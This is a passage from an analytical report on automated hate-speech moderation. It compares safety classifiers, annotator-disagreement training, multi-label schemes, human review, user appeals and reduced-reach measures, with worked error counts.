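| OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |

The first column makes the models look less accurate than they are on individual policies. If each text came with five policies (an invented number) and the errors were independent, 46.3% would mean about 86% accuracy on each policy, since 0.86⁵ ≈ 0.46. Training for the task clearly helped, because the safeguard model beat the model it was based on by 14 percentage points. None of these figures measures accuracy on quoted or reclaimed slurs separately.

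Chance and Chang added a statement to ShieldGemma's hate-speech policy that reclaimed language is not a violation, then scored the 300 IYKYK texts again. ShieldGemma's F1 score for recognising reclaimed use rose from 0.45 to 0.64, the largest gain in the study. Its average violation score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed texts, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. Chance and Chang conclude that the model had become more lenient without becoming better at telling the two apart, although the larger fall for reclaimed texts might suggest some ability to distinguish them.

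The added sentence therefore worked much like a higher threshold. About 59% of the IYKYK texts are reclaimed, so leniency helps there. In a set of 900 attacks and 100 harmless posts, the same leniency could let through several attacks for every harmless post it kept from being flagged.

Prompts that taught GPT-4 the difference between use and mention offered a better tradeoff. They greatly reduced wrongful flags on counterspeech, though GPT-4 caught slightly less hate. Counterspeech usually includes an objection that a model can detect, while a reclaimed slur may come with no such clue.

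Written policies have other limitations. Chance and Chang could not test the same remedy on LlamaGuard 3 or WildGuard, because the prompt did not change those systems' criteria. The gpt-oss-safeguard models process only text, so they would miss a slur in a photographed note. OpenAI also warns that the models' written reasoning can include invented material, such as rules that differ from the operator's policy.

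They are also slow and expensive to run on everything. For its internal Safety Reasoner, OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to choose what the larger model checks. This suits a platform mainly worried about wrongful removals, because the larger model can clear harmless posts that the smaller ones flagged, though it can't catch attacks they missed.

### Training on the spread of judgements

Instead of using the majority's label, a developer can train on the share of annotators who would report a post, q. If two of six would report it, q is one third. The log loss for a score p becomes:

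L(p) = −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

The loss is lowest when p = q, so training moves the score towards 0.33. The score then estimates the share of people who would object.

Using the spread of annotators' answers instead of a majority vote can help with rare harmless uses. Suppose every annotator recognises an open attack as hateful, but only 30% recognise a certain kind of reclaimed joke as harmless. A majority vote would usually label both hateful. Scores based on the spread would be close to 1 for the attacks and about 0.7 for the jokes, so a threshold of 0.8 could separate them. But a veiled insult that only 70% of annotators recognise as hateful would also score about 0.7, so it would stay up too.

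In *Dealing with Disagreements*, Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2022) tested a related method that gives a model a separate output for each annotator. On seven yes-or-no tasks involving hate speech and emotions, it matched or beat models trained on majority labels. Its uncertainty also tracked the annotators' disagreement more closely than standard estimates did, which is useful for deciding which posts to send to human reviewers.

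Keeping every annotator's answer also saves data that would otherwise be discarded, such as the EXIST memes for which no label received enough votes. But a method that learns from disagreement still depends on whom the developer asks. If no annotator belongs to the targeted group, the answers won't include that group's reading.

### Separate labels for wording, stance and target

A system can also label the words, the writer's stance and the target separately. A platform could then use the first label to ban slurs from advertisements, and all three to judge ordinary posts. Chiril and colleagues were better able to sort French tweets about sexism when they divided the question in two.

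Finer labels are harder to assign correctly. Chance and Chang asked models to choose among eight contexts for each slur, including quotation, counterspeech, sarcasm and recollection. Adding definitions to the prompt improved most models' overall accuracy but made them worse on the b-word, where they had been doing best. With the definitions, one model, WildChat, began using only three of the eight categories. The people who labelled the same texts also barely agreed about context.

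Errors also accumulate across labels. A system that was right 90% of the time on each of three labels, independently, would get all three right for only 73% of posts. If the stance label is wrong, an attack can pass as a report. A single "hateful" label can fail in the same way, but with separate labels a reviewer can at least see which judgement to check.

### Sending uncertain posts to people

Chance and Chang recommend automating decisions only for categories where the speaker's identity doesn't affect the meaning, and using human review for the others. They also want the affected communities to help write the policy.

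In the worked example, the operator could remove posts that score 0.9 or higher, leave up those below 0.5, and send the 370 in between to reviewers. If the reviewers judged 80% of each kind correctly, they would wrongly remove 11 harmless posts and leave up 63 attacks. With the automatic decisions, the totals would be:

| Method | Harmless posts removed | Attacks missed | Human reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
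| Automatic, threshold 0.5 | 70 | 45 | 0 |
| Automatic, threshold 0.9 | 15 | 360 | 0 |
| Reviewers judge the middle scores | 26 | 108 | 370 |

Human review is a good compromise here, but people have to check more than a third of the posts. The benefit also disappears if they judge the posts badly. If they removed every post containing a slur, the result would be the same as with a threshold of 0.5, at much greater expense.

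The system also has to identify its uncertain cases. Models that reason before scoring tend to give scores near 0 or 1, so few posts fall in the middle. According to the Oversight Board, Meta uses language models to take some posts that probably break no rule out of reviewers' queues. This gives reviewers more time for harder cases, but they never see an attack that the model wrongly clears.

### Letting users say that an exception applies

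Writers know why they posted something, so a platform can ask them. Meta's option for doing this began with a Facebook user's meme about the Armenian genocide. The meme adapted a cartoon of a character facing two buttons, with the Turkish flag in place of the character's face. One button was labelled with the claim that the genocide was a lie, and the other with the claim that the Armenians deserved it. Meta removed the meme as hate speech. A majority of the Oversight Board found that it condemned hatred, and in 2021 the Board recommended letting people state in an appeal that an exception to the hate speech policy applied. Meta added the option to Facebook in August 2023 and to Instagram that November, according to its *Adding Context to User Appeals* (2025).

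The Oversight Board's *2023 Annual Report Shows Board's Impact on Meta* reports more than seven million appeals in February 2024. Eight in ten of those appealing used the option to add context. Of these, one in five said they wanted to raise awareness and one in three said they were joking. That comes to more than a million claims of raising awareness and nearly two million of joking in one month. The Board describes all of these as appeals against hate-speech removals, but Meta says the option covers any policy, so the number involving hate speech may be lower.

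These figures measure how often people claim an exception, not how often they deserve one. Suppose that 90 of the 100 harmless writers and 300 of the 900 attackers in the worked example claimed to be raising awareness. Then 90 of the 390 claims, or 23%, would be true, and a platform that restored every such post would restore 300 attacks.

A user's claim about what a post means is more useful as a reason to review the post again, along with its thread. The Oversight Board's *AI and Automation Paper September 2024* (2024) recommends letting users explain satire, awareness-raising or condemnation to whoever reviews the appeal, human or AI. The reviewer still has to take the explanation into account. The author of the Arabic account's post stated in the caption that they didn't condone the words in the pictures, but Meta removed the post twice.

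Appeals also come only after a post has been removed. Wang and colleagues suggest asking people their purpose as they post, which would give moderators evidence and writers a moment to reconsider. They cite research in which prompts and similar obstacles reduced offensive language, though reducing offensive language isn't the same as identifying honest quotations. They expect companies that profit from effortless sharing to resist.

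### Milder actions than removal

The minority in the Odisha case listed alternatives to deleting the video, including blocking it in one region, reducing its spread and attaching a warning. Meta told the Oversight Board that nothing short of removal would deal with the danger. For partly removed carousels like the Argentine poem, the Board suggested notifying authors and letting them amend or delete the rest. Coral's earlier system let commenters rewrite a draft that scored too high before posting it.

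A milder action makes each mistake less harmful but doesn't make mistakes rarer. In the worked example, a platform could delete only the posts that score 0.9 or higher and show the middle group to fewer people. It would then delete 15 harmless posts instead of 70, and the other 55 would lose part of their audience. This fits the Polish research on reclaimed slurs, where the harm came from strangers overhearing them. A gay man's friends would still see his greeting, but fewer outsiders would.

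Writers may not notice when a platform reduces a post's reach, and they can't appeal against a decision they don't know about. Reducing reach also leaves 315 attacks online in the example, and a smaller audience doesn't help some targets. The grooms will read the stranger's insult under their own photograph even if the platform shows it to nobody else.
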